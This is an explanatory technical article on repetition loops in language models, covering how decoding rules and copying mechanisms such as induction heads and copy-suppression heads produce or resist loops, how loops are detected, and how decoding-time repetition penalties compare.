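# Repetition control learned by language models compared with repetition penalties at decoding

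## What a repetition loop is and how generation produces one

A repetition loop is a failure of text generation in which a language model writes the same or nearly the same span of text again and again, often until it reaches its output limit. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It adds each new token to the text so far, called the context, and computes the next token from the extended context. No step in this procedure checks whether the model is repeating earlier text.

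Repetition loops are easy to find in models that people use in late 2026. *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (van Strien, December 2026) describes them in models that transcribe scanned pages. On a blank page from an 1881 Russian entomology journal, OvisOCR2 wrote the typing-practice sentence about the quick brown fox 1,490 times and stopped only at its limit of 16,384 tokens. Three other models wrote the same sentence once and stopped. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard* scores such models on 2,165 pages that experts transcribed by hand from six natural-history volumes. In its November 2026 edition, 19 of the 26 models looped on at least one page, and the worst looped on more than 6% of the pages.

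### From scores to a token

The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary holds only four tokens and that, after "The bridge crosses the", their logits are 4 for "river", 3 for "valley", 2 for "road" and 1 for "harbour". The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. This gives "river" a probability of 64.4% and "harbour" 3.2%.

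Decoding is the procedure outside the model that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes "river" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "river" about 64 times in 100. Before the draw, the decoder can adjust the probabilities by dividing every logit by a temperature and then applying softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it.

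| Token | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, then top-p 0.9 or min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 4 | 64.4% | 86.5% | 45.5% | 66.5% |
| valley | 3 | 23.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| road | 2 | 8.7% | 1.6% | 16.7% | 9.0% |
| harbour | 1 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% | removed |

The last column shows truncation sampling, which draws only from the more probable tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total reaches p. Here p is 90%, and "river" and "valley" total 88.1%, so top-p also keeps "road" and excludes "harbour". The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. Min-p, as Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) define it in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps a token if its probability is at least a base value times that of the top token. They recommend a base of 0.05 to 0.1.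 With a base of 0.1, the threshold in the example is 6.4%, which again excludes only "harbour".

The two rules agree on this toy distribution but can differ at high temperature. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a sentence about rainbows ends with "dispersion of", and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3, that probability falls to 34.4%. Top-p still keeps "water" and "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

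Top-p sampling came out of an early study of loops, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), in which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues generated passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, a now dated model with 762 million parameters. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase of two or more tokens at least three times in a row. By this measure, 73.66% of passages from greedy decoding were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of human passages. Sampling from the full distribution produced loops in only 0.22% of passages, but the text became incoherent. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are sampled often enough to derail the text. Top-p sampling at 0.95 cut off the tail, and 0.36% of its passages were repetitive, close to the human rate. They named the failure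 degeneration and argued that people don't write the most probable text because they avoid stating the obvious.

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that the probability of a phrase rose each time the phrase recurred, which they called a positive feedback loop. This finding held up better than the conclusion one might have drawn from those numbers, that sampling cured repetition and the remaining job was to choose a good threshold.

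### Why one repeat leads to another

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition affects a model's token probabilities. They repeated a sentence many times, fed the result to a model, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. With "I love oranges", for instance, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". The model had 750 million parameters and was trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of more than 100 million words. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikitext-103, 1,000 sentences from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

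A single earlier copy made more than 90% of the tokens more probable than they were the first time. Further copies raised the probabilities almost without interruption until they levelled off. This happened even with the random strings, but the probabilities rose faster and higher for sentences that were probable to begin with. That difference matters for greedy decoding, which produces such sentences. Xu and colleagues call this pattern the self-reinforcement effect.

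Language models learn to repeat sentences even though their training text gives them almost no loops to imitate. In Wikitext-103, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the sentence before them. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model takes a shortcut by copying what followed the same words earlier, so that after "I love oranges", a second "I love" leads it to predict "oranges" again. This copying is useful nearly everywhere else in a text, and researchers usually attribute it to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict what followed it.

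The effect also appears in newer and larger models. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated the measurement on eleven open, instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, with up to 200 copies. They report log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the loop continues to the probability that it does not. After 200 copies, the typical token's log-odds ranged from 6 in the model with the weakest effect to 18 in the model with the strongest. Even log-odds of 6 correspond to a 99.75% probability that the loop continues.

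Copying and the decoding rules together can trap the model in a loop. Suppose the model has written "The bridge crosses the river." several times, and copying has raised the logit of "river" from 4 to 7 while the other three logits stay the same. The probability of "river" is now 97.3%. Sampling from the full distribution would still leave the loop at this token about once in 37 attempts. Under top-p 0.9, "river" reaches the threshold alone, so the decoder discards every other token and the probability of "river" becomes exactly 1. Min-p 0.1 has the same result, because its threshold is now 9.7% and the next most likely token, "valley", has a probability of 1.8%.

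Chen and Wang call this state a lock, and they give the exact condition for each rule:

- Greedy decoding locks as soon as the loop's next token is ahead of every rival.
- Top-p, with p above one half, locks when that token's probability reaches p.
- Min-p locks when the token is more than 1/base times as probable as its nearest rival, so more than ten times with a base of 0.1.

Whether temperature affects locking depends on the order in which the software applies temperature and truncation. By default, llama.cpp truncates first, so temperature has no effect on whether a position locks. The transformers library applies temperature first. Earlier in the loop, when the logit of "river" was only 5, its probability was 83.1%, and top-p 0.9 alone would keep "valley" as a candidate. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.7 beforehand would raise "river" to 93.1%, and top-p would then remove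 "valley".

A loop continues only if every token of its span is repeated, so until it locks, each token is a chance to escape. If each of the six tokens in the bridge sentence (counting the full stop) has a probability of 97.3%, the probability of another full copy is about 85%, and of ten more in a row about 20%. At 99.75% per token, the chance of another hundred copies is better than one in five. A loop can therefore last a very long time without locking. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026), from Liquid AI, a company that trains small models, reports substantial looping at a temperature of 0.67 and attributes it to the repeated token becoming so close to certain that hardly any probability is left for other tokens.

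### Three kinds of loop

The bridge sentence is a verbatim loop, the simplest kind. Two other kinds look different. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found all three in Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, when they asked the models for long factual lists.

In a collapsed list, the entries converge on one answer but the numbering continues correctly, so no line is an exact copy of the one above. The smallest Gemma 4 model, asked to list the 88 constellations, got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for every number from 48 to 88. With its reasoning mode off, it produced a similar collapse in seven out of eight runs.

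A self-correction loop has no fixed wording. Lazaridis and colleagues describe the largest Gemma 4 model spending thousands of tokens on the title of one episode of *The Wire*, proposing it, questioning it, writing that it will start over, and proposing it again. They call this "doom looping", but Liquid AI uses "doom loop" for a span that recurs word for word.

One kind of loop can turn into another. Some of the self-correction runs in Gemma 4 eventually settled into a short template and then became verbatim loops. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found the same order of events in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They sorted the sentences of a run into 200 groups by the model's internal state at each sentence. Well before any text repeated word for word, the sentences were cycling through the same few groups in different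 words. When the verbatim loop began, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped abruptly towards zero.

Duan and colleagues also measured how often models loop, using 700 problems they built to provoke loops, such as long division to many places and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, looped on 62% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading closed models of 2025, looped on about 5% in their thinking modes, nearly always by cycling through digits. Neither looped on a set of competition mathematics problems. I would not read 62% as the rate in everyday use, but the 5% shows that the weakness extended well beyond small models.

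### How to detect a loop

One family of measures counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Xu and colleagues measure the share of 4-grams in a text that duplicate an earlier one. Three copies of the bridge sentence contain fifteen 4-grams, of which six are distinct, so the share is 60%. Their model scored 44.20% under greedy decoding, compared with 1.10% for human text. This measures the degree of repetition, but someone still has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as too repetitive.

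Other detectors look for a repeated span, commonly at the end of the output, because a loop that never stopped continues to the end. Van Strien's check uses compression instead. A compression program stores a repeated string as a reference to its earlier copy, so loops compress well. For example, the last 500 bytes of the quick-brown-fox output compress to 11.6% of their size.

The rules' thresholds differ a good deal. The right-hand column below gives the number of copies of "The bridge crosses the river." that each rule requires when the output contains nothing else.

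| Detector | What counts as a loop | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Holtzman and colleagues | At least 2 tokens, 3 times or more, at the end | 3 |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | An exact span of 5 to 40 tokens, 3 times or more, at the end; or 4 consecutive lines that match once list markers are gone | 3 |
| Liquid AI | A section that occurs 4 times or more, over at least 60 characters | 4 |
| Chen and Wang | At least 4 tokens, 5 times or more in a row, covering at least 60 tokens | 10 |
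| van Strien | At least 3,000 characters of output, with the last 500 bytes compressing below 30% | about 100 |

Neither detector is consistently stricter than the other. Lazaridis and colleagues ran both on the same 400 outputs of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and Liquid AI's flagged 181 while theirs flagged 74. On a sample of 81 outputs from Gemma 4, Lazaridis and colleagues' detector flagged more. Human reviewers, who did not know the detectors' verdicts, judged 44 of the 81 repetitive. They initially disagreed on 12 of the 81, which a third judgement settled. Of the 44 repetitive outputs, Lazaridis and colleagues' detector caught 36 and Liquid AI's caught 26. Twelve of the 18 that Liquid AI's missed were collapsed lists, in which the changing numbers break up the exact match. Lazaridis and colleagues' detector missed long blocks that exceeded its 40-token bound or varied from one pass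 to the next.

A loop rate therefore means little without the rule used to identify loops, and rates from different papers cannot be compared directly. None of these five tests detects a self-correction loop whose wording keeps changing.

A cruder sign of a loop is that the output reached its length limit. This works well on the leaderboard's book pages, because the limits were far above the length of a real page. Van Strien's compression check flagged 736 of 749 looped outputs there, with 51 false alarms among about 40,000 normal pages, though he chose the thresholds on the same data. On historical newspapers, the length limit is an unreliable sign. Fewer than half of the 190 pages that reached it were loops, and the others had more text than the limit allowed.

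### Repetition that belongs in the text

Van Strien read through twelve false alarms from a second collection, and eleven were tables with padding and rows of empty cells. Another came from the index of a bird book, where dotted lines lead from each name to its page number. These transcriptions are correct, but the compression check responds to them much as it does to a loop.

Lazaridis and colleagues saw the largest Gemma 4 model go through the alphabet to check for missing constellations before giving its list. It wrote "(none)" after W, X, Y and Z, and their detector misclassified the four matching lines as a collapsed list. In eight such runs, the model went on to produce all 88 names and stopped by itself.

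Ordinary prose also contains repetition. Xu and colleagues point to names, set phrases and proverbs, which a long article has to use many times and which contribute to the 1.10% of duplicate 4-grams in human text. Program code and structured data reuse the same identifiers on almost every line. Users may also ask for repetition. When Chen and Wang asked models to repeat a text verbatim, the models completed more than 90% of the requests under their default settings. At the level of single tokens, these cases are much like a loop, in that the next token is very probable because it has appeared in the same place before.

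### Inside the weights or outside them

Any method of limiting repetition has to act on that probability, and it can do so in two places. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to compute its logits. Some control may arise in pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers can also add it through further training, as Xu and colleagues and Liquid AI do.

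The second place to control repetition is the decoder, where a repetition penalty lowers the logits of certain tokens based on the text so far, without changing the model's weights. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a family of such penalties, along with bans on repeating an n-gram, as the standard response to loops during generation. It also evaluates a newer penalty called DRY, which penalises a token only if it would extend a verbatim repeat of earlier text.

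In the bridge example, either approach could lower the score for "river" from 7 back to 4, so that the text could continue with "valley". A model that had learned repetition control would compute the 4 itself from everything in the context, including any sign that the user wanted the sentence repeated. With a decoding penalty, the model would still compute 7, and the penalty would then subtract 3 because "river" had already appeared.

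## The repetition control that models acquire in pretraining

Language models learn some control over repetition during pretraining. Some of their attention heads lower the logit of a token when the model is about to copy it from earlier in the text. Researchers know far more about the heads that do the copying. The suppressing heads are the natural candidates for a learned control on loops, but nearly all the evidence about them comes from ordinary text without loops.

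### Heads that copy

Most language models today are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into logits for the next token.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a weight for the current position and for every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It then adds information from the heavily weighted positions to the current vector. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token's position a large weight. Researchers separately study a head's QK circuit, which sets the weights, and its OV circuit, which determines how the head changes the output when it attends to a given token.

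Induction heads are the best-known copying heads. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. Suppose the text so far is "The bridge crosses the river. The bridge". At "crosses", a head in an earlier layer records that the preceding token was "bridge". At the second "bridge", the induction head uses this information to attend to "crosses" and raises that token's logit.

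The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so induction heads are useful for much more than verbatim copying. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that repetition makes even random strings more probable. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and in the same period the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models showed that they caused much of this improvement, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

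Copying from earlier in a text helps a model predict the next token during training because real text reuses its own phrases, but it doesn't always help. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) distinguishes how often a token recurs in a training text (frequency) from the share of those recurrences in which the following token recurs as well (reliability). In the paper's example, four tokens recur and two of them are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 50% and a model that copied at every opportunity would be wrong half the time.

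### A head that suppresses copying

The most detailed account of a head that corrects such errors is McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*. They studied GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters and twelve layers of twelve heads each. The head is L10H7, which means head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. It therefore sits close to the output, where it can respond to what earlier layers predict. Its main job takes three steps:

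1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", so that "war" can win.

Without the head L10H7, GPT-2 Small completes the phrase as "love and love". In a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the earlier layers also predict a repeated word, a third "Adobe" where "passwords" belongs, and L10H7 weakens that prediction.

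McDougall and colleagues also examined the head's weights across the whole vocabulary, since a few good examples can mislead. They calculated how its OV circuit changes every logit when the head attends to a single token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. The exceptions were mostly function words such as "of", "that" and "the". On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

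For the QK circuit, they calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. In 95.72% of cases, it was that same token. This calculation simplifies what happens on real text. When they recomputed the head's attention from the predicted tokens alone, they recovered only 25% of its effect, and a more elaborate version recovered 61%. Something else in the vector also affects the head's attention, but they could not identify it.

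Their broadest test removed everything from the head except copy suppression. The head could only lower an attended token's own logit, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They used KL divergence to measure how far this moved the model's output probabilities from normal, and compared that with the shift from replacing the head's entire direct output with its average. By this measure, the stripped-down head preserved 76.9% of the original effect, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. Measured by the absolute change in the model's prediction error, it preserved only 45%.

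L10H7 can suppress variants of a word as well as the exact token it attends to. When it attends to "prisons", it can suppress "prison" more than "prisons", and it has a similar effect on different capitalisations and verb forms. A rule that matches exact tokens would miss these variants.

Copy suppression also seems to explain heads that Olsson and colleagues had found earlier, which McDougall and colleagues call anti-induction heads. Like induction heads, they attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but they lower its logit instead of raising it. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several models for anti-induction on repeated random tokens and for copy suppression on sentences with names. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores correlated strongly, and in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 scored highest on both. A head that suppresses any predicted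 copy would also show anti-induction, because induction heads predict that the token will be copied.

They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia, a family of open models for research on training. How common such heads are in today's much larger models is unknown.

### Why training rewards suppression

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lowering the probability of a token copied from earlier in the text therefore increases the loss if that token comes next and reduces it if another token does.

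Suppose that, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers give "love" a logit of 3, "war" a logit of 2, and all other tokens, counted as one option, a logit of 1. The head then lowers the logit of "love" by 2.

| | Probability of "love" | Probability of "war" | Loss if "war" comes next | Loss if "love" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 66.5% | 24.5% | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| After suppression | 21.2% | 57.6% | 0.55 | 1.55 |

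Suppressing the copied token, "love", lowers the loss by 0.86 when "war" is right and raises it by 1.14 when "love" is right. Suppression therefore reduces the average loss if the copied token is right less than about 43% of the time in situations like this one. The earlier layers gave "love" a probability of 66.5%, so the head helps by correcting their overconfidence.

The measurements of L10H7 are consistent with this account. L10H7 stands out among the heads in GPT-2 Small because it spreads probability over more tokens and makes the model less overconfident, whereas most heads do the opposite. On real text, it improved predictions on average, although it made them worse almost as often as it made them better.

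McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for why such a head forms, but test none of them. The head may form to reduce overconfidence in general, or to correct crude copying by earlier layers. The third explanation applies only to models that, like GPT-2, use the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits. Sharing the matrix makes a model prone to predicting the current token again, and the head could counteract this. This explanation cannot be complete, because the weaker heads in Pythia formed in models without a shared matrix.

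Under any of these explanations, training rewards accurate probabilities, with no separate reward for avoiding loops. In the bridge example, subtracting the 2 that made "war" the most likely word would only lower "river" from 7 to 5. Greedy decoding would still choose "river", while top-p sampling at 0.9 could choose "valley" again. Moderate suppression could therefore delay a lock without ending the loop.

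Training also gives the model little reason to suppress repetition more strongly as copies accumulate. When a human text has repeated a passage many times, as in a song or table, another copy is often correct, and suppressing it would increase the loss. Because pretraining scores the model on existing text, the model does not have to continue from its own mistakes, and the loops it generates do not affect the loss.

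McDougall and colleagues give an example in which L10H7 suppresses a correct copy. John and Mary go to a store, and the text ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the correct next word is "John". Other heads copy "John" to the output, and L10H7 lowers its score, but not enough to change the model's first choice. Weak suppression helps here because the copy is correct, but in a loop it would let the repetition continue.

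### Copying develops first

If suppression corrects copying, copying should appear earlier in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traced both through saved training checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Dahiya and Blondin used sentences of the same kind, which mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". They recorded whether the model preferred the correct name, "Mary", to the repeated one, "John".

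The models started at chance, fell below it, and only later learned the task. The 160M model reached its low point 2,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run, when it preferred the right name in 31.7% of cases. Its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily at the time. The dip also appeared in all nine further runs with a different random seed, data order or set of starting weights.

At the low point, a group of heads was already promoting the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name shifted the preference towards the right answer at every model size. When Dahiya and Blondin changed only the name that these heads received from its first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead, which is good evidence that they copy.

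The suppressing side was almost inactive. In each fully trained model, Dahiya and Blondin picked the head that did most to favour the right name, which it does by suppressing the repeated one, and looked at the same head earlier in training. They also copied the head's final weights into the model at the low point and changed nothing else.

| Model | Head's attention to the repeated name at the low point | Attention at the end of training | Share of the total improvement recovered by the transplant | Accuracy after the transplant |
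|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.9% | 93.4% | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| Pythia 410M | 6.2% | 33.6% | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| Pythia 1B | 1.4% | 52.7% | 40.5% | 81.0% |

In the 160M model, the head's attention rose from 0.9% to 84.9% within the next 1,000 steps, just as accuracy began to recover. The transplant shows that what this head learned is enough to reverse the early preference in many sentences. At the end of training, the 160M model still chose the right name 78% of the time when the head's output was replaced, so other parts of the model contribute too.

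Two independently trained GPT-2 models both developed copying before suppression. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why. Suppression may be useless until there is a copy to suppress, or the order may come from the training data. Only experiments that interfere with training could distinguish these explanations.

The suppressing heads that Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia may not work exactly like L10H7. When the model has to choose between two names, L10H7 lowers the score of the correct name, because that is the name GPT-2 Small is about to copy, whereas the Pythia heads lower the score of the wrong one. Dahiya and Blondin selected the heads by their effect on this choice, so it is unclear what the heads do in longer text or in a repetition loop.

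### What sustains a loop

As a loop continues, the model has more repeated text to copy. Duan and colleagues found that attention in reasoning models concentrates on the first few tokens of the text and on the most recent ones. This is efficient in normal writing, but once repeated text fills the recent context, attention to those tokens rises abnormally, which makes the same tokens more probable again.

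In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) attribute repetition to induction heads in particular. They asked models to repeat a token a set number of times, from 2 to 512, and the models often continued far past that number. To measure the role of induction heads, they selected the 2% of heads with the largest effect on a synthetic copying task and calculated their share of all heads' effect on the output. They call a share of 65% or more "toxicity". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose sharply during the request for 512 repetitions and stayed low on ordinary test questions.

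The title overstates this result. The user had asked for repetition, so the task requires heavy use of copying heads, and it remains unclear why the model fails to stop. As a remedy, they divided the output of the induction heads by a factor that grows with the length of the output. They report that the model then followed requests for up to 512 repetitions, but their own comparison of scaling rules lists 118.9 repetitions for a request of 512, so the model apparently stopped far too early.

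Besides attention heads, each layer contains a feed-forward network made up of thousands of simple units called neurons. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that become more active when repetition begins. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters, and compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons showed a large increase. Most of these were in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle of the model, and the strongest became more active as the repetition went on.

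Switching these neurons off from the onset reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, so most loops remained. Switching them on in normal text produced repetition. In a passage about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then began to copy sentences from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying in general rather than any particular token. But activating random neurons also made many texts repetitive, so almost any disturbance can push these small models into a loop.

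Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, compared repetition neurons with induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They took 100 texts that had become repetitive under greedy decoding and removed components from the point where the repetition began. Removing the top 3% of induction heads, 31 of 1,024, sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts. Removing more heads brought some of the repetition back, and removing random heads also helped a little.

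Removing the same 31 heads also made the model worse at recognising patterns from examples, such as the alternation in "XHXH". Its success rate on inputs that contained a pattern fell by 53 to 77 percentage points across five tasks. Removing 250 repetition neurons from the last layers lowered it nearly as much. Removing 250 from the middle layers worked better, because it reduced repetition while pattern recognition fell by only 2 to 7 points and translation quality hardly changed. Lazaridis and colleagues apply the same idea to the weights of a single neuron.

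In an informal experiment on GPT-2 Small, disabling induction heads had the opposite effect, increasing repetition. After "The capital of India is", the intact model's top prediction was "home", but with its induction heads disabled it was "India". Over a larger set of prompts, disabling the six strongest induction heads increased local repetition, a measure of how many tokens recur within a short window, while disabling six other heads left it almost unchanged. The increase was greatest with about four induction heads disabled and shrank as more were disabled. Results for GPT-2 Medium were similar.

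Both results can be true because the studies measured repetition differently. Local repetition counts single words that recur soon, whereas Doan and colleagues counted a text as repetitive only if the same ten tokens appeared three times at regular intervals. Induction heads may sustain a long verbatim loop and also help the model use its context well enough to avoid repeating a recent word. The models also differ greatly in size.

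The effect of removing a head is a poor guide to how much that head contributes in the intact model, because other heads can compensate for the loss. When McDougall and colleagues disabled three copying heads in GPT-2 Small, later heads partly made up for them. L10H7 and a second suppressing head accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less copying to suppress. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) adds that induction heads partly duplicate one another.

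### Suppression during loops

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, come closest to observing suppression in an actual loop. They gave Pythia-1.4B the openings of 16,000 human sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It began to repeat itself in 82% of cases. For each of these natural loops, they built a second prompt containing only the looping span, written twice, so that the model would produce the same output by plain copying. They then estimated whether each attention head's output favoured the next token of the loop or the most likely alternative.

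The model produced the same words through different processes in the two cases. In the natural loops, its confidence was high from the start and most heads promoted the loop to some degree. With the copying prompts, its confidence was low at first, most heads had little effect, and a few accounted for most of the repetition. One head strongly promoted the loop in the first case and suppressed it in the second. Two others were active in both, but in the natural loops they peaked only after two cycles. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop can begin for other reasons and then trigger the copying mechanism once the text contains enough repetition.

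Their findings only partly support the idea of a built-in guard against repetition. With the copying prompts, some heads opposed the repetition, and they grew in number and strength with every cycle. This pattern is expected from copy suppression, since the suppressing heads respond more strongly to a more confident copy. However, the repetition continued. In the natural loops, where a guard would be most useful, no head opposed the repetition to a significant degree.

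Neither result is conclusive. Mahaut and Franzon estimated each head's contribution but did not remove any heads, and they are unsure what the opposing heads do. Pythia may also be a poor choice for studying this, because McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in it than in GPT-2.

The link between copy suppression and the avoidance of loops is unproven, because no direct test appears to have been published. Such a test would disable the suppressing heads, let the model generate text freely and count the loops. GPT-2 Small would be the obvious model to start with, but disabling L10H7 alone would not be enough. The second suppressing head, L11H10, partly compensates when L10H7 is disabled, so the number of loops could stay the same even if copy suppression does prevent them.

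## The case for stopping loops at decoding

People who favour control at decoding propose a remedy that doesn't depend on a model's suppressing heads to prevent loops. A program can detect a verbatim loop by comparing the latest tokens with earlier ones, without any knowledge of the heads or neurons that cause it. The decoder can make this comparison before choosing each token and lower the logit of any token that would continue the repetition.

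A repetition penalty works on any model whose logits the decoder can change, and it needs no training. According to *Don't Repeat Yourself*, loops are especially common in long chats and in the small or compressed models that people run on their own computers. Someone who downloads such a model can change a decoding setting in seconds, but usually doesn't have the data or hardware to retrain it.

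Developers can also change the repetition penalty for each request. An application can penalise repetition when it drafts a story and turn the penalty off when it fills in a table. A change to the model's weights affects both tasks, unless the developer keeps two versions of the model.

The effect of a decoding rule is also unusually easy to predict. Chen and Wang point out that as long as a loop continues, its next tokens are known in advance, so one pass of the model over the repeated text gives the logits at every position. A developer can then multiply the loop's token probabilities under any decoding rule to get the chance that it continues for a given number of further copies. In one check, the calculation gave 78.6% and actual sampling gave 78.9%. A developer can compare many penalties this way before using any of them, but has to carry out a training fix before measuring its effect.

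How well this works depends on which tokens the rule penalises. The oldest rules penalise every token that has appeared before.

### Penalties on single tokens

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the multiplicative penalty alongside a model with 1.63 billion parameters. Their motivating example was a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some to Melbourne, Sydney and other cities, so sampling sometimes produces a wrong answer. Greedy decoding would always answer Canberra, but it tends to fall into loops on longer texts. They wanted the penalty to prevent these loops while keeping the accuracy of greedy decoding.

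"CTRL: A Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation" (2019) introduced a rule that divides the logit of every token the model has already generated by a constant, θ (theta), greater than 1. A θ of 1 changes nothing, and the paper recommends about 1.2 with greedy decoding. It adds that the method works only if the model's probabilities are already reliable enough.

The formula fails when a logit is negative. For example, dividing −6 by 1.2 gives −5, which makes the repeated token more likely. A user reported this in 2019 to Hugging Face, the company behind the transformers library, according to *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026). The correction, now standard, divides positive logits by θ and multiplies negative ones by θ, so both decrease.

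Presence and frequency penalties subtract instead. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, gives a single formula for the two:

new logit = old logit − (frequency penalty × count) − (presence penalty, if the count is at least 1)

The count is the number of times the model has already generated the token. The presence penalty is a fixed deduction however often the token recurs, while the frequency penalty grows with every use. OpenAI suggests values of about 0.1 to 1 to reduce repetition moderately. Values up to 2 suppress it strongly but can noticeably lower the quality of the text, and negative values encourage repetition.

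No-repeat n-gram blocking is stricter. It bans any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text, which amounts to setting the token's logit to minus infinity. With n set to 4, a model that has written "The bridge crosses the river." can write "The bridge crosses" again but cannot follow it with "the".

The table applies these rules to the bridge loop after six copies have raised the logit of "river" to 7. The alternatives "valley", "road" and "harbour" have not appeared and keep their logits of 3, 2 and 1.

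| Rule | New logit of "river" | Probability of "river" |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7 | 97.3% |
| Multiplicative, θ = 1.2 | 5.8 | 91.9% |
| Presence, 1 | 6 | 93.0% |
| Frequency, 0.5 | 4 | 64.4% |
| No-repeat 4-grams | minus infinity | 0% |

The frequency penalty undoes the effect of copying in this example, because six deductions of 0.5 add up to 3. The multiplicative and presence penalties leave "river" above 90%, so top-p at 0.9 would still discard every alternative.

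All three penalties ignore the order of the tokens. They lower the score of "river" by the same amount whether the model is about to complete the bridge sentence for the seventh time or write for the first time that someone swam in the river. They also lower the scores of full stops, commas and line breaks, which every text has to reuse. N-gram blocking depends on token order, but it blocks a harmless repeat of a four-token phrase as strictly as the hundredth copy of a paragraph.

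### The arbitrary zero of the logits

Unlike the subtractive penalties, the multiplicative penalty also depends on each logit's sign and distance from zero, even though the position of zero is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels out. Training acts on the logits only through these probabilities, so it does not favor any particular position for zero.

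Suppose a token that has already appeared has a logit of 4, and its only rival, which has not appeared, has a logit of 3. Without a penalty, the first token has a probability of 73%. With θ at 1.3, its logit falls to 3.08 and its probability to 52%. If both logits are 10 higher, the unpenalised probability is still 73%, but the penalty lowers the first token's logit from 14 to 10.77, below the rival's 13, and its probability drops to about 10%.

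| Logits of the repeated token and its rival | No penalty | Multiplicative, θ = 1.3 | Presence, 1 | Multiplicative on log-probabilities, θ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 73% | 52% | 50% | 71% |
| 14 and 13 | 73% | 10% | 50% | 71% |
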